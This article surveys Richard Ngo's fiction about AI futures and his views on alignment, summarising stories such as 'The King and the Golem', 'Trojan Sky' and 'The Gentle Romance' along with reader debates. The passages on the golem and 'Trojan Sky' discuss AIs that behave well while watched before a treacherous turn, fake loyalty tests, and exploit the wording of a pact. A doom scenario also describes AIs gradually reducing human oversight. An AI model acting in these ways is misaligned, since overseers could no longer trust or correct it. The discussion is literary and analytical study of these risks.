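# Narrative Ark: Richard Ngo's fiction about AI futures

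## What is Narrative Ark, and why does an AI researcher write fiction?

Narrative Ark is a free Substack newsletter of short stories about advanced artificial intelligence and the societies that might follow it. Richard Ngo, a philosopher and AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, started it in 2023. In December 2025, Encour Press published *The Gentle Romance: Stories of AI and Humanity*, a collection of the stories, most revised and three new. Ngo also posts his fiction on LessWrong, a web forum that many AI safety researchers read, and the stories rely on a few ideas that the forum's regulars take for granted.

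### Alignment, AGI and mind uploads

Alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers or users intend, even when nobody can check it. In one common training method, people rate a system's behaviour and engineers adjust the system towards what the raters liked. This works only while the raters can tell good behaviour from a convincing imitation. Ngo discussed alignment at length in *Dreamers and Doomers*, a 2026 interview on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. He finds the basic worry, that people should be extremely careful when they build something smarter than themselves, very solid but too abstract to support many conclusions, because it doesn't specify which goals a dangerous AI would have or how those goals would hurt anyone. He thinks a version precise enough to prove things about would already be most of the way to a solution.

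AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the thinking work people can. Ngo thinks the term is too vague for anyone to put a date on. He told Manifold that someone in 1500 could hardly have forecast the Industrial Revolution without knowing what an industrial revolution was. He prefers to ask whether an AI can do what a person does over ten seconds, a hundred seconds, a day or a month. He expects that time span to grow gradually over the next ten or fifteen years, and he thinks robustness is proving harder than people used to assume. An AI running a company, for example, would have to act sensibly for a year while clever people tried to cheat it out of its money.

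By November 2026, Ngo had made a specific prediction in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, his running page of brief posts on LessWrong. He predicted that superintelligence would not arrive within eight years, but that events would move so fast that people who had expected it to would seem to have been right. Several readers objected. One had just changed his estimate from 2035 to 2031 because AI had taken over nearly all his programming work years earlier than he expected.

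A mind upload is a person's mind scanned and run as software, so that somebody can copy, edit or delete it. Ngo pointed out to Hsu that people disagree about whether uploading counts as dying, which makes even "everyone dies" an ambiguous forecast. When another interviewer on the same episode assumed that he would happily step into a teleporter, Ngo said he would rather wait for one that left the original intact. He saw no reason to destroy a copy of himself, and said that ideally there would be versions of him all over the place.

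### From DeepMind to independent research

Ngo grew up between New Zealand and Vietnam, his father's country, and was reading LessWrong by high school. He studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford, took a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge, and became a research engineer at DeepMind in London. There he worked with Jan Leike on early training from human feedback, which at the time meant training simulated robots to hop around or navigate mazes. Ngo recalled that very little of DeepMind's work involved language, because its leaders believed an intelligent system had to learn by acting in a physical or simulated world.

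He was struck more by how confused everyone seemed about the large questions, such as what people meant by AGI and what the arguments about human extinction rested on. He left to pursue these questions in a PhD at Cambridge on the philosophy of machine learning, which he says was not really a field then and barely is one now. He stayed for a year, and then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, messaged him on Facebook.

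Altman wanted an in-house futurist. Ngo took the job, moved to San Francisco and met Altman regularly. He faced few of the usual pressures to produce publishable work, and he doubts that DeepMind, with its preference for academic credentials, would have let him create such an unusual role. One of his Manifold interviewers remarked that whenever someone asks online for the most rigorous case for taking AI safety seriously, people recommend a paper of Ngo's. He has since lost some faith in that kind of writing. He said he used to write papers partly hoping to pass the problem to somebody more competent, and he now tries to work on it directly.

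Ngo has resigned from OpenAI, and his LessWrong profile now lists him as a former alignment and governance researcher, "now independent". He works on agent foundations, the attempt to build a theory of intelligence from fields such as game theory and probability. His hypothesis is that every mind is a society of sub-agents with different goals, which form alliances and quarrel. He explains putting off going to bed this way, and suspects that similar principles govern political parties and the personas inside a language model. As a loose example, he notes that conflict tends to push two camps towards opposite positions, and that training a model towards one set of values can make the opposite set easier to bring out. This view of the mind gives him an obvious reason to be interested in characters who split, merge or run in several copies.

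Ngo nearly gave up his independence in the summer of 2026, when Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, offered him a job as a staff research scientist and then withdrew the offer. Ngo wrote on LessWrong that he had signed the offer and then told Resolution about a politics curriculum he planned to run. Its topics include racial IQ differences and anti-white racism, and it also contains a good deal of rationalist writing. Resolution's leaders worried that his public political opinions, especially his tweets, would make it harder to recruit other researchers. Ngo thinks withdrawing the offer was wrong both ethically and for the sake of the research, but at least one commenter thought Resolution had every reason to be scared.

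As part of his defence, Ngo argued that anyone who wants to understand how more capable beings might disempower less capable ones should study colonialism, because it is probably the best example available. He also argued that discussions of AI risk would be less vague if people looked honestly at past power struggles. He draws on human history and institutions both when he reasons about AI and in many of his stories.

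### The newsletter and the book

The first stories date from mid-2023. Ngo sent them to subscribers and posted them on LessWrong, where he collected them into a sequence (a set of linked posts). The newsletter also includes some poems, such as one about "epistemic status" notes, which LessWrong writers use to tell readers how sure they are of what follows.

In January 2025, Asimov Press, a publisher of writing on science and technology, ran "The Gentle Romance", the story that later gave the book its title. Ngo told his subscribers that he had put more time and effort into it than into any other story, and that it was about living through the transition to utopia. "Trojan Sky", a much darker story, followed in about March. Ngo then published no fiction for eight months before announcing the collection on 10 November 2025. It came out on 12 December as a 224-page paperback of 22 stories. In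 *Book Announcement*, Ngo (2025) credited Jessy Wu and Marlene Baquiran of Encour Press with making it a much better book. He wrote that the stories are connected by the struggle to hold on to an identity while technology changes everything around it.

He counts the three new stories among his favourites. "Lentando" takes place in a future modelled on *Accelerando*, Charles Stross's novel about a family living through runaway technological change. Both titles are musical directions, Stross's for speeding up and Ngo's for slowing down. The heroine, Liza, is a "zero-knowledge consultant" whose copies, each due for deletion, struggle to hold the world together. Her job title comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Clients would value an adviser who reads their secrets, gives an answer and then ceases to exist,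 but the adviser might mind being deleted.

In Ngo's "The Biggest Short", two traders make a fortune by buying and selling reputations while they struggle to preserve their own. The title recalls *The Big Short*, Michael Lewis's book about the investors who bet against the American housing market before 2008.

"Kuhn's Ladder" is about a simulated utopia whose inhabitants run into glitches they can't explain, which seem designed to stay hidden. The title presumably refers to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who argued that scientists work within a shared picture of the world until anomalies pile up and they abandon it. That would be harder to do in a simulation, since whoever runs it could remove the anomalies. Ngo told Hsu that he trusts philosophers of science more than other philosophers because they know what it looks like to solve a problem.

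The book seems to have ended a phase of the newsletter. In late May 2026, Reletter, an outside index, listed 26 issues of *Narrative Ark*, and the newest was still the announcement of the collection.

### Three kinds of story

In *Stories*, his introduction to the LessWrong sequence, Ngo sorts his fiction into the following three groups and recommends a starting point for each.

| Category | What Ngo does in it | Where he suggests starting |
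|---|---|---|
| Traditional short stories | Concentrates on the human side of the future | "The Witness" |
| Vignettes and fables | Explores an idea more directly | "The Ants and the Grasshopper" |
| AI autofiction | Describes the world as a future AI might see it | "Succession" |

The third label, autofiction, usually means a novel in which the main character is more or less the author and the events are lightly fictionalized from the author's life. Ngo isn't an AI, so he uses the word partly as a joke, but it also describes the effect he wants, which is an account from the inside by a narrator that takes its own existence for granted and sees no need to explain it to humans. He warns that these stories assume more technical knowledge than the others, so newcomers will probably do better to start with "The Witness".

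The groups also differ in how literally a reader should take them. A fable can use a golem or an insect to make a point about trust or foresight without being plausible. A traditional story about uploaded people should be taken more literally, since Ngo thinks something like it could happen. *The Gentle Romance Book Review*, by an outside reader, sensibly describes the collection as a range of possibilities, mostly realistic and some allegorical, and warns against reading it as a set of predictions.

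### Why fiction?

Ngo wrote in *Stories* that he values fiction because "it forces concreteness", both about the future and about how people or AIs would experience it. A forecaster can write that AI will transform the economy without giving details, but a storyteller setting a scene in that economy has to decide who still has a job, what the job involves and whether the person doing it is proud or ashamed of it.

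His non-fiction has lately been moving in a similar direction. In November 2026 he was planning an essay around a list of wild feats, such as an AI removing a mountain within a week or designing a tree that can launch itself into space. He thinks too many people treat the word "singularity" as permission to stop being curious, and he wants readers to work out, mechanism by mechanism, how the world would get to each feat.

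Every detail that makes a scenario more vivid also makes it less likely to come true as written, and readers tend to notice the vividness but not the lower odds. So the stories are weak evidence about what will happen. They are more useful for finding possibilities that nobody had considered, and Ngo's criticism of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about AI, suggests that he cares more about this. He told Manifold that Yudkowsky concentrates on assigning probabilities to hypotheses and updating them as evidence comes in, when "all the hard work is in thinking of the hypothesis in the first place". He similarly complains that academic papers require a clean formalism from the start, even a wrong one, and leave no room for a vague idea that the writer gradually sharpens. Ngo was talking about research both times, not defending fiction, but both remarks also make a good case for writing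 it.

When asked on Manifold how he pictures the future, Ngo described layers. Far out in space, things may be so strange that nobody would recognise the inhabitants as minds. Earth might be preserved as a relatively normal place, with groups such as the Amish living much as they do now. He is interested in the borders between layers, and especially in how a much more capable society could keep treating a less capable one decently. He offered humanity's treatment of animals as a small-scale case of the same problem, and elites' treatment of everyone else as an example of what not to do.

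He said that in many of the stories he tries to extend today's legal systems, economic systems, and people's psychology and relationships into that setting. "The Biggest Short" is clearly one of these. Another is a post-apocalyptic story, evidently "Trojan Sky", in which he tried to get as close to zombies as was physically plausible.

Ngo shows the same habit when he talks about disaster. When one of the interviewers asked for his most plausible doom scenario, he began with partisan politics. Rivals in a domestic struggle, such as Republicans and Democrats or the Chinese Communist Party and everyone else, hand more and more of the government to AIs in order to win. Those AIs gradually reduce human oversight, and there may be no single moment when people lose control. The outcome could range from kindly rule by AIs that don't trust humans to outright slavery. Ngo still calls himself a fairly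 happy person, and he doesn't want people to try to shape the world while paralysed by fear. He sometimes wonders whether he should sound gloomier to convey his real views.

In *Book Announcement*, Ngo wrote that static text will probably soon stop being the best way to tell stories, and that he wants to work out what will succeed the short story. He didn't suggest what that might look like. At the time, he had a few more conventional stories in progress, including his most ambitious so far. A year later, a LessWrong commenter sketched a future in which robots forcibly upload everyone. Ngo replied that he wasn't sure it was plausible, but that it made him want to write some similar scenarios that were, after he finished a few other things.

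## What do the stories say about trust between people and stronger AIs?

Ngo deals with trust most directly in "The King and the Golem", a short fable from 2023. In Jewish folklore, a golem is a clay figure brought to life by the right written words. In Ngo's version the words are on a scroll inside its head, and the scroll roughly corresponds to the trained network in a real AI. The king has everything he wants except trust, because anyone near him might be after the throne. Before he builds a golem, he offers riches to whoever can bring him the most trustworthy thing in the kingdom.

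### The search for something trustworthy

A teacher brings her book of lessons and argues that nobody can know the future, but people can rely on mathematics, chemistry and history. The king gives the book to his scholars, and each finds new errors. A farmer offers his plow, which he knows in every detail, but it keeps sinking too far into the soil near the palace, which is richer than his own. Machine learning engineers are familiar with the farmer's problem, since a system that did fine on familiar data can do badly on data of another kind.

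A merchant presents a sick old beggar he met on the road. The beggar seems to have no reason to betray the merchant, since he has no family, will die soon and gets everything he needs from him. When the king asks how he became so poor, the beggar says that his neighbours wouldn't help when his crops failed, bandits murdered his son, and his wife fell ill and died while working for a pittance. The merchant had met the beggar's needs without asking what else he might want. The king promises him revenge on all those who wronged him if he will denounce the merchant, and the beggar soon agrees.

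A mother brings her young daughter, raised to say and do only good things. She admits the girl has strayed once or twice, but says firm discipline corrected her. The king forbids anyone to discipline the child for a month, and by the end she is as wild as any child in the palace. Of the candidates, the girl is probably the most like a modern AI, whose trainers also correct bad behaviour when they see it and have to hope that the good behaviour lasts when they stop looking.

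An economist argues that individuals are unpredictable but that large numbers of them follow laws, which he has set out in tables. The king points to a trend that changed fifteen years earlier, and the economist gives a long explanation that he came up with only afterwards. The king promises him a great reward if he predicts the next change and a great penalty if he gets it wrong, and the economist leaves court that night. One LessWrong reader suggested that he was just risk averse. That would be sensible around this king, but before leaving, the economist searches his tables for an answer and finds none.

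The last candidate is a mirror. A philosopher tells the king that, by the king's own standards, only the king himself is trustworthy. The king orders him whipped. The philosopher protests that this would be unjust and that the king would lose his subjects' loyalty. The king concedes that these are good arguments, but asks why he should listen to them when they come from someone less trustworthy than himself. The philosopher takes it all back. A ruler who trusts only himself can't use anyone else's advice, including advice that would save him from a mistake.

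### The golem's tests

So the king has his craftsmen and scholars build a golem, which takes years. For the next year he and many others supervise its work, writing down each mistake to be fixed, until months go by without one. He tempts it with freedom, fame and fortune, but it refuses them all. He lets it do as it likes in the palace, and the servants report that it behaves perfectly. Then he sends it to work all over the city, in every kind of job, and it makes the kingdom rich.

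These are good tests, and they address the earlier failures fairly closely. The golem has worked in unfamiliar soil, refused bribes and behaved well without discipline. But the servants were still watching it in the palace, and a clever golem would have known that.

Meanwhile, scribes keep shrinking the writing on the scroll to fit more knowledge in. The golem starts helping the scholars, then the officers who enforce the king's laws, and it often finds a way to get what the king wants without causing the usual resentment. One day the king hears about another problem it has solved and realises that it has become wiser than he is. He never decided to hand over his kingdom, but he lost power gradually, as people do in Ngo's harsher doom scenario.

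A monarchy also makes the golem's position unusually dangerous, because the whole government already depends on the king. Ngo argued on Manifold that people who worry about terrorists building bioweapons have a reason to concentrate power, but those who worry about an AI takeover have a reason not to, since an AI would then have only one place to seize it from.

### Why the offer to burn proves little

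The king summons the golem to his garden and tells it that if it were plotting against him, he could no longer notice or stop it. The golem replies that its makers built and raised it to be trustworthy, and that none of its mistakes came from malice. The king points out that plenty of scheming courtiers also seem trustworthy. The golem then proposes that the king test it by ordering it to set fire to the building while it stands inside, and says it will obey.

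The golem cost a fortune, and the king sees at once that it may be able to predict he'd call off the order at the last minute. The golem agrees that a disloyal golem with that much foresight might make the same offer, but says that its instructions compel it to be loyal. Neither the king nor any single scribe can check this, because so many men worked on the scroll for so many years. At the end of the fable, the king takes off his crown and weighs it in his hand, and the two stay there in silence until the sun has set.

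The king fears what alignment researchers call a treacherous turn, in which an AI that behaved well while it was weak acts against people once it is strong enough. A weak AI with bad intentions has every reason to behave well, so the king would see a record of good behaviour whether or not the AI meant well. One reader complained that Ngo stopped just before the possible turn without revealing what happened. Another replied that this was surely the point, because people today also have to decide without knowing.

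Some invented numbers, not taken from the story, make the king's reasoning easier to follow. Suppose he starts at even odds, imagining 100 loyal golems and 100 disloyal ones. If 80 of each kind would offer to burn, then 80 of the 160 offers come from loyal golems, and hearing an offer leaves him at 50%. If 80 loyal golems but only 40 disloyal ones would offer, then 80 of the 120 offers come from loyal golems, and he moves up to 67%. However dramatic the offer is, its value as evidence depends on how much more often loyal golems would make it than disloyal ones.

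Running more of the weaker tests would help him less than he might hope, because a golem patient enough to fake one would have the same motive for faking the others. Seven tests that each doubled the odds would take him above 99% only if they were independent. Going through with the fire would tell him more, but it would destroy the golem.

The remaining option is to read the scroll, which for an AI means understanding what goes on inside it. Ngo told Manifold that the deep learning revolution can be seen as what happened when AI researchers gave up trying to understand cognition. He considers evaluations, the standard tests of a model's behaviour, a shallow kind of understanding, and compares relying on them to measuring living things without looking for the principles of evolution or genetics. He isn't much more impressed with interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings,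 and thinks its researchers don't really know what they are looking for. He hopes his theory of minds as groups of sub-agents will eventually give them something to look for. The king is better off than an AI company in one respect. His scribes wrote the scroll in words they understood, and it has only become too long to check, whereas the numbers inside a neural network are set by a training process and not written by anyone.

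### Could the king do better?

One reader thought the king could find out whether to trust the golem, since the craftsmen could build more golems, put them in situations where they have to sacrifice themselves to save others, and watch what they do without telling them it's a test. With enough golems, the king would have proper statistics. Somebody replied that the golem might foresee this, in which case its copies would keep sacrificing themselves until the king was satisfied. According to a further reply, they might not do so if the golems had different ultimate goals.

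Whether the test catches a disloyal golem therefore depends on what the golem wants. It would probably catch one that wants the throne for itself, since that golem gains nothing by burning so that a copy can rule. But a golem that wants some result in the world, and knows its copies want the same result, could burn and leave the rest to bring it about. Since the copies would all carry the same scroll, a hundred successful tests might also be closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. The proposal is still better than the king's garden conversation, because it tests how golems act when faced with a real fire.

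Simulating the golem has a similar problem. One reader noted that even a computer that could predict the golem's response to the order wouldn't help if the golem followed updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the best overall policy and sticks to it even when doing so makes it lose. The simulated golem would walk into the fire, because people trust real golems whose simulations do that.

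A different objection is that the contest never made sense, because the king could only recognise the winner if he could already recognise trustworthiness, and then he wouldn't need a contest. This seems too strong, since he can catch many failures, such as a plow that sinks or a beggar who takes a bribe, without being able to certify a success. Judging is harder when the thing being judged can understand the test better than he can. Another reader noticed that the king has been trusting people all along, including the subjects who carry out his orders and the craftsmen he relies on to build the golem honestly.

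The longest objection in the thread concerns fairness to AIs. The objector argued that people lie, have poor insight into their own motives, turn violent when cornered and would never agree to die on request to prove their loyalty, so we shouldn't demand of an AI what no human would accept. A commenter answered that we do hold powerful systems, such as courts and governments, to high standards, including a good deal of internal transparency, and that the main question is whether AIs belong in that group. The objector replied that judges don't know all their own reasons either, and gave examples such as harsher verdicts just before lunch. Somebody else pointed out that many of those findings hadn't held up.

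The comparison with powerful institutions fits this story better, since the king is thinking of making the golem his permanent right hand. On Manifold, Ngo applied the same principle to people, saying that if the heads of AI companies see themselves as trying to gain an extremely large amount of power, it's reasonable to hold them to matching standards. He recalled OpenAI staff arguing over the scandal about its non-disparagement agreements, which stopped people criticising the company. Some said this was fairly normal for a hedge fund, and others answered that they weren't trying to be a hedge fund.

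He also expects it to matter whether AIs trust people. He told Hsu that at some point AI companies will care a lot about what their own AIs think of them, and that a chief executive may want to be trustworthy so that the AIs will make deals and do research willingly instead of undercutting the company. The king hasn't thought about this. He offered the golem freedom to test whether it would accept, and a golem with wishes of its own would have learned to be careful about anything he offered later.

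### What the strong owe the weak

Even if the king chooses well, he only delays the point at which the stronger side's behaviour matters most. Ngo said in the same interview that biological humans won't be in charge forever, though he hopes for upgraded humans or for successors that have something of us in them. Almost everyone might end up about as far behind the technological frontier, and as irrelevant to the labour market, as he takes Africa to be now.

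Ngo explores this question in *The ants and the grasshopper* (2023) by repeatedly retelling Aesop's fable with different endings. In the first version, a starving grasshopper that has sung and danced all summer asks some ants for food, and the disgusted ants go back to work. In the next, the ants are sympathetic but explain that feeding it would create the wrong incentives, and they feel rather proud of being clever enough to refuse.

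Then the grasshopper turns out to have stored food and lost it in a flood. The ants feed it, word spreads, and soon hundreds of animals come with sad stories, more than the ants can feed. The ants start vetting claims, and the paperwork grows until other creatures pool their food in large storehouses that can handle it. When several storehouses fail in one year, the ants respond with regulation and taxes. Eventually they produce no food, and some of them have become petty tyrants. In the next ending, the ants use this history as their reason for refusing to share, and are quietly pleased to have a respectable excuse for keeping everything.

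In *The ants and the grasshopper*, Ngo takes the ants' worries seriously, since fraud and bureaucracy do ruin charities. But every argument the ants find leaves them with the grain, and that should make anyone suspicious. In one ending, a single ant brushes past the grasshopper and whispers that it will bring food at dusk: "We can preserve the law and still forgive the deviation." When Ngo moved this line earlier in the story, a reader objected that it had felt like the climax of the bureaucratic part, where one individual can still do something kind inside a grotesque system. Ngo thought about it on and off for several years and moved it back.

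Two short endings are much nastier. In one, the rejected grasshopper huddles with others for warmth, they turn into locusts, and the swarm destroys the colony. In the other, the ants know about locusts, so they kill the grasshopper before it can finish asking and feed it to their queen. A stronger party that fears a treacherous turn has a motive to strike first. People are the stronger party while AIs are weak, but they may later be in the grasshopper's position.

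In the final part, the ants are machines racing to colonise the universe, and the grasshopper is the last remnant of the humans who preferred laughter and love to expansion. Charity would go against the ants' nature, so the grasshopper offers a trade under "timeless decision-theoretic protocols". Timeless decision theory is Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons the same way. Two such agents can make and keep a bargain even when one cannot punish the other. The ants take the grasshopper's energy reserves, extract small computing tricks from its mind and store the rest of it, to run again once there is nothing left to conquer. Ngo leaves the grasshopper "waiting for summer", so we never find out whether the ants keep their side of the bargain.

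This is a pretty limited account of what the strong owe the weak. The grasshopper gets its promise because it has something to offer, even if that speeds the ants up only slightly. A deal like this wouldn't help creatures that can't bargain, such as the animals in Ngo's own example, and only the ant who whispers would feed them.

### Trust from the AI's side

The narrator of "Succession", which Ngo posted in December 2023, is the sort of machine the ants have become. It is a probe weighing a few hundred kilograms that arrives in a new galaxy tens of millions of years after launch. It spends several years building the first copy of itself from a rocky planet. After making more copies, it builds a telescope big enough to pick up a signal from home. The signal carries a more intelligent version of its own mind, which it installs. Then it takes the solar system apart, mines the star for energy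 and spends 100,000 years firing probes at other galaxies.

In a way, the probe's makers have solved the king's problem. They can't supervise the probe from millions of light years away, so they send it replacement minds. When aliens make contact, the probe installs another upgrade and feels its motivations rearrange around preparing for their arrival, which doesn't trouble it. A commenter pointed out that this scheme could stop probes from drifting away from their creators' aims over such long periods. But it depends on the probe being willing to build the telescope and install whatever arrives, which is the same obedience the king can't verify.

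Readers also questioned the engineering. One objected that data can be stored so densely that the probe could have carried all its software. Ngo calculated that one extra gram might require 100 million kilograms of antimatter, assuming a billion kilograms of fuel per kilogram of probe and a hundred launches for each arrival. But he conceded that the telescope was probably a mistake. Another reader then suggested that the telescope could receive strategies discovered after the launch, and Ngo declared this the official explanation.

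The aliens are about as advanced as the probe's makers, and neither side assumes the other is good. The aliens send blueprints for the computers that will run the negotiations, and have presumably studied the designs enough to spot almost any tampering. The narrator admits that it could get round these precautions with more time, but the alien probe is due in a few thousand years, so the narrator builds exactly what the aliens asked for. Each side then gets half the computing power. They draw a border and begin adjusting their values towards each other's, starting by ruling out whatever the other side finds most abhorrent.

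Unlike the golem, the narrator doesn't claim to be loyal. It behaves honestly because the aliens have arranged things so that it can't cheat in time, and because their home galaxies would eventually find out. This arrangement is much sturdier than the king's, but it only works if each side can check the other's work. Humans facing something far cleverer wouldn't be able to write the blueprints. The narrator eventually falls behind the newer minds that take over the negotiations. They let it become a celebrity, and it spends most of its time playing simulations of galactic conquest. It finally has a place in the civilisation it worked for and the decent retirement one would want for humans, without having had to ask for it.

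### A bargain with a loophole

In "Trojan Sky", a bargain between unequal sides goes wrong. A boy in a desert village grows up memorising rules, above all never to look at the night sky. Patterns of light in the sky, and on the skins of animals called screensnakes, can overwrite a human mind and turn the person into a twitching "glitcher". At thirteen he stares at a screensnake for several minutes and seems unharmed, but the chief exiles him in case he was harmed. He finds another village, whose leader, Shaman, also believes himself immune and studies captive glitchers in the hope of finding a cure.

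Shaman's theory is that humans once had real power and negotiated a pact that protects them from direct attack, and that the AIs have been finding ways around its terms ever since. Ngo confirmed the outline in the comments and added that the human negotiators made sure sunlight would still reach the Earth but forgot to rule out visible satellites, so the AIs covered the sky with a screen. The ants in the fable might at least intend to honour their deal, whereas these AIs follow only the wording of theirs, and people have grown too weak to renegotiate it.

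The boy works with Shaman for months and learns to move his fingers in time with the glitchers' mumbling. Then Shaman, in a moment of clarity, tells him that nobody is immune. The two of them are a subtler kind of glitcher, made to pass as human and to research ways of producing more. The boy kills him, burns the notes and stabs himself in the desert. Until that night he had sincerely believed he was helping people. The king in the garden worries that his golem is lying, but it could also, like the boy, be sincere and wrong about itself.

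## What happens to people when minds can be copied, edited and merged?

The boy in "Trojan Sky" never agrees to what the AIs do to his mind. Consent is also the main difference between two of Ngo's stories about mind uploads. In "Masterpiece", artists compete to edit copies of one man. In "The Gentle Romance", a lonely programmer gradually modifies his own mind until he is part of a hivemind, and he is very happy about it.

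### A man as raw material

Ngo's "Masterpiece", posted in February 2024, is written entirely as a call for entries to the fourth annual MMindscaping competition. The theme is "Weird and Wonderful", and entries close on 6 March 2057. Every entrant starts from the same mind upload, MMAcevedo, edits it, and submits the result with a description of the edits.

MMAcevedo comes from "Lena", a short story that the science fiction writer qntm wrote as an encyclopedia article. The title refers to a photograph of a woman called Lena, which engineers used for decades as a standard test image. In the story, Miguel Acevedo becomes the first person with a working brain scan, in 2031. Courts rule that he has no right to restrict its use, so anyone can copy it, and the copies start out as willing workers. When a LessWrong reader asked whether ordinary people in that world thought this was all right, another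 pointed to factory farming, which continues even though many people object to it.

qntm later published a follow-up post with the title "'Lena' isn't about uploading". In a MetaFilter thread about it, *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), one user noted that the site's earlier discussion of the story had dealt almost entirely with hypothetical uploads and had barely touched on the present day. Readers could easily make the same mistake with "Masterpiece". Apart from the uploads, nearly everything in it is already familiar, including the sponsors, the volunteers who screen entries and the grumbling about low-effort submissions.

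The judges look for technique, novelty and artistry. For technique, they reward elegant edits and mark down brute force. Entrants may put the upload through a few thousand episodes of reinforcement learning, in which software repeatedly rewards or penalises a mind's behaviour until the behaviour changes. They would lose points for running millions. Acevedo's copy presumably lives through each episode, but the organisers set the limit purely for the sake of craftsmanship.

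The judges' guidance on novelty is nastier, because they no longer count demonstrations of extreme pleasure or pain as new, which means that earlier entrants tortured copies of Acevedo so often that the judges lost interest. For artistry, they suggest exploring themes from his life before the upload.

The organisers also describe some past winners. "Discord" was a copy with several personalities that loathed each other. It reliably fell into a coma after ten to twelve hours, and the judges admired this predictability and found the coma a satisfying ending. "MMAvocado" believed it was a talking avocado and felt existential horror. The judges admired how well the delusion held up while the rest of the copy's knowledge stayed largely intact. "Live Loop" was probably the gentlest winner. A program turned its thoughts and emotions into a symphony and played the music back to it.

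Nobody in the document defends any of this, because its readers in 2057 wouldn't need persuading. The organisers are enthusiastic throughout and leave today's reader to work out what it was like to experience each winning entry.

The previous year, some people entered copies optimised to argue against mindscaping. The organisers call this hypocrisy and threaten to ban anyone who does it again. They are partly right, because whoever made those copies edited a mind without asking, and a copy trained to protest is a poor guide to what Acevedo himself thinks. But a copy trained to be content would be just as poor a guide, and the organisers have no rule against those. They don't think to ask an unedited copy, and Acevedo never speaks in the story.

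This world has laws against "mindcrime", which covers offences such as identity scrambling and "qualia splintering" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as what pain is like), so lawmakers evidently accept that an upload can feel things. The organisers decline to advise on what is legal, but they mention that no artist has ever been prosecuted over an entry. The American Digital Liberties Union, which might be expected to object, is a sponsor, and its director is one of the judges.

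"Notes from a Prompt Factory", also from 2024, is about a more openly cruel character. Its narrator, heavily influenced by the spiteful narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, sits in a basement goading AIs to work faster and sends the slow ones to a "punishment wall". When an AI called 457 suggests that he seems low and might do better with more friends, he punishes it indefinitely. A colleague points out that his results are well below average although he punishes more than anyone else. The supervisor tells him to treat his AIs better and then leaves him alone, partly because the narrator knows the chief executive of their biggest customer. One reader recalled Frederick Douglass's argument that slavery brutalised the overseers too, and worried that absolute power over AIs could brutalise people even if the AIs felt nothing.

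### From a pair of glasses to a hivemind

The unnamed hero of "The Gentle Romance" starts out with augmented reality glasses. He keeps their AI assistant switched off because he hates the thought of something watching and judging him the way people do. He has little social life and plays a space colonisation game on his commute. But each app has its own AI with its own quirks, and eventually he gives in and turns the assistant on.

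The assistant understands him so well that conversations with humans begin to feel like hard work. They argue about the future. He thinks a lot of people are just killing time until they die, and he bets that posthumans will be disgusted by how primitive we were. The assistant predicts instead that he will look back and love his current self.

He could undo the early changes by taking the glasses off. A college friend he has always had a crush on keeps beating his AI-supplied jokes, because she reads her assistant's suggestions as abstract images, which is faster than reading text. He asks her whether the images might carry subliminal messages, then learns to read them in about a month. The glasses also help him follow people's emotions and remember what they told him, and he joins a book club.

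He then signs up for a service that predicts what he would think after longer reflection. When he solves a problem, the software asks which summary would have been most useful to an earlier version of him, and it gradually learns to supply such summaries in advance. He calls this model his meta-self. It picks up his habit of calling himself an idiot, which he finds jarring to hear from outside, so for a few days he records only gentle messages. The voice becomes kinder, which helps him be kind to himself. Soon his meta-self meets with other people's meta-selves and settles things without him.

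Once he buys an ultrasound brain scanner, his meta-self can work directly from his thoughts. He hears separate voices for his wishes to be respected, to be good and to be desired. He comes to see them as parts of himself that hurt him only because they don't know how to work together. As they settle down, he spends more time with people. He meets Elena at a writing event, and his meta-self prompts him to ask her out. After their first date, he traces a feeling of danger back through old rejections, decides that he is tougher than he used to be, and calls her.

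A later headset records individual neurons, so he can run copies of parts of his mind in the cloud. He worries whether the copies know what is happening and whether they fear being shut down. To keep their memories he needs a neural lace, a surgical implant that can write to his brain as well as read it. He thinks about it for weeks before getting one. Its safeguards make him check every edit two or three times, and he can then remember what each copy went through.

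He marries Elena. Over the next decade his meta-self spreads across hundreds of processors, until his brain is a small component that slows down the rest. They lie side by side in a hospital, holding hands, while their bodies drift into a final sleep that he barely feels.

A few months later, they merge at a second wedding, and Ngo changes the pronoun from "he" to "ze" for the merged person. To have children, ze runs both halves of zir mind backwards to infancy and picks three of the many possible ways to combine them. The children learn physics by launching simulated rockets, find four-dimensional geometry obvious, and soon move on to places too alien for their parent to follow.

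With more free time, ze looks up old friends, some of whom have formed a hivemind. Part of zir has always wanted to be exceptional and objects to joining, until ze realises that ze only wanted to be special enough to belong somewhere.

When a call goes out for volunteers to settle other stars, the hivemind can't agree whether to go. It splits up for a while so that each original member can decide alone, and Ngo returns to the pronoun "he". The hero wonders how he endured the loneliness for so many years. He decides immediately and is sure Elena will feel the same. Then he thinks of the cynical young man he once was and tells him "I love you". The last sentence breaks off halfway through a list of what he will experience.

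So the assistant's prediction was right. But his AI helpers have spent decades making him gentler with himself, and a system that can shape a man's feelings can easily predict them. He would probably love his old self after a long life with good advisers, but he might also do so after very skilful manipulation. Like the golem's offer to burn, the fulfilled prediction is only weak evidence of whether he was well advised or manipulated.

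### Where the story came from

At the end of the story, Ngo credits "The Gentle Seduction", Richard Schwartz and Nick Cammarata without saying what he took from each. "The Gentle Seduction" is a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler whose heroine accepts a series of small, clearly useful enhancements from a man who loves her. Ngo told LessWrong readers that he doesn't usually plot his stories, but that Stiegler's gave him a broad idea of where this one would go.

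Schwartz developed Internal Family Systems, a psychotherapy in which patients talk to the conflicting parts of themselves. The brain scanner scenes show more or less this therapy, done with more advanced equipment. Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, writes about meditation and self-love, so he probably influenced the hero's attention to bodily sensations, and perhaps the ending.

The story is much more concrete than most of Ngo's fiction, largely because a friend who read an early draft commented "like what?" about fifty times, wherever he had been vague. Ngo said this was extremely valuable and almost broke his will to finish, and working through the comments took him about a year. Each stage of the future he describes is easy to picture and most are easy to want, which makes it harder to notice how much the hero has changed.

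### Do small steps justify the end state?

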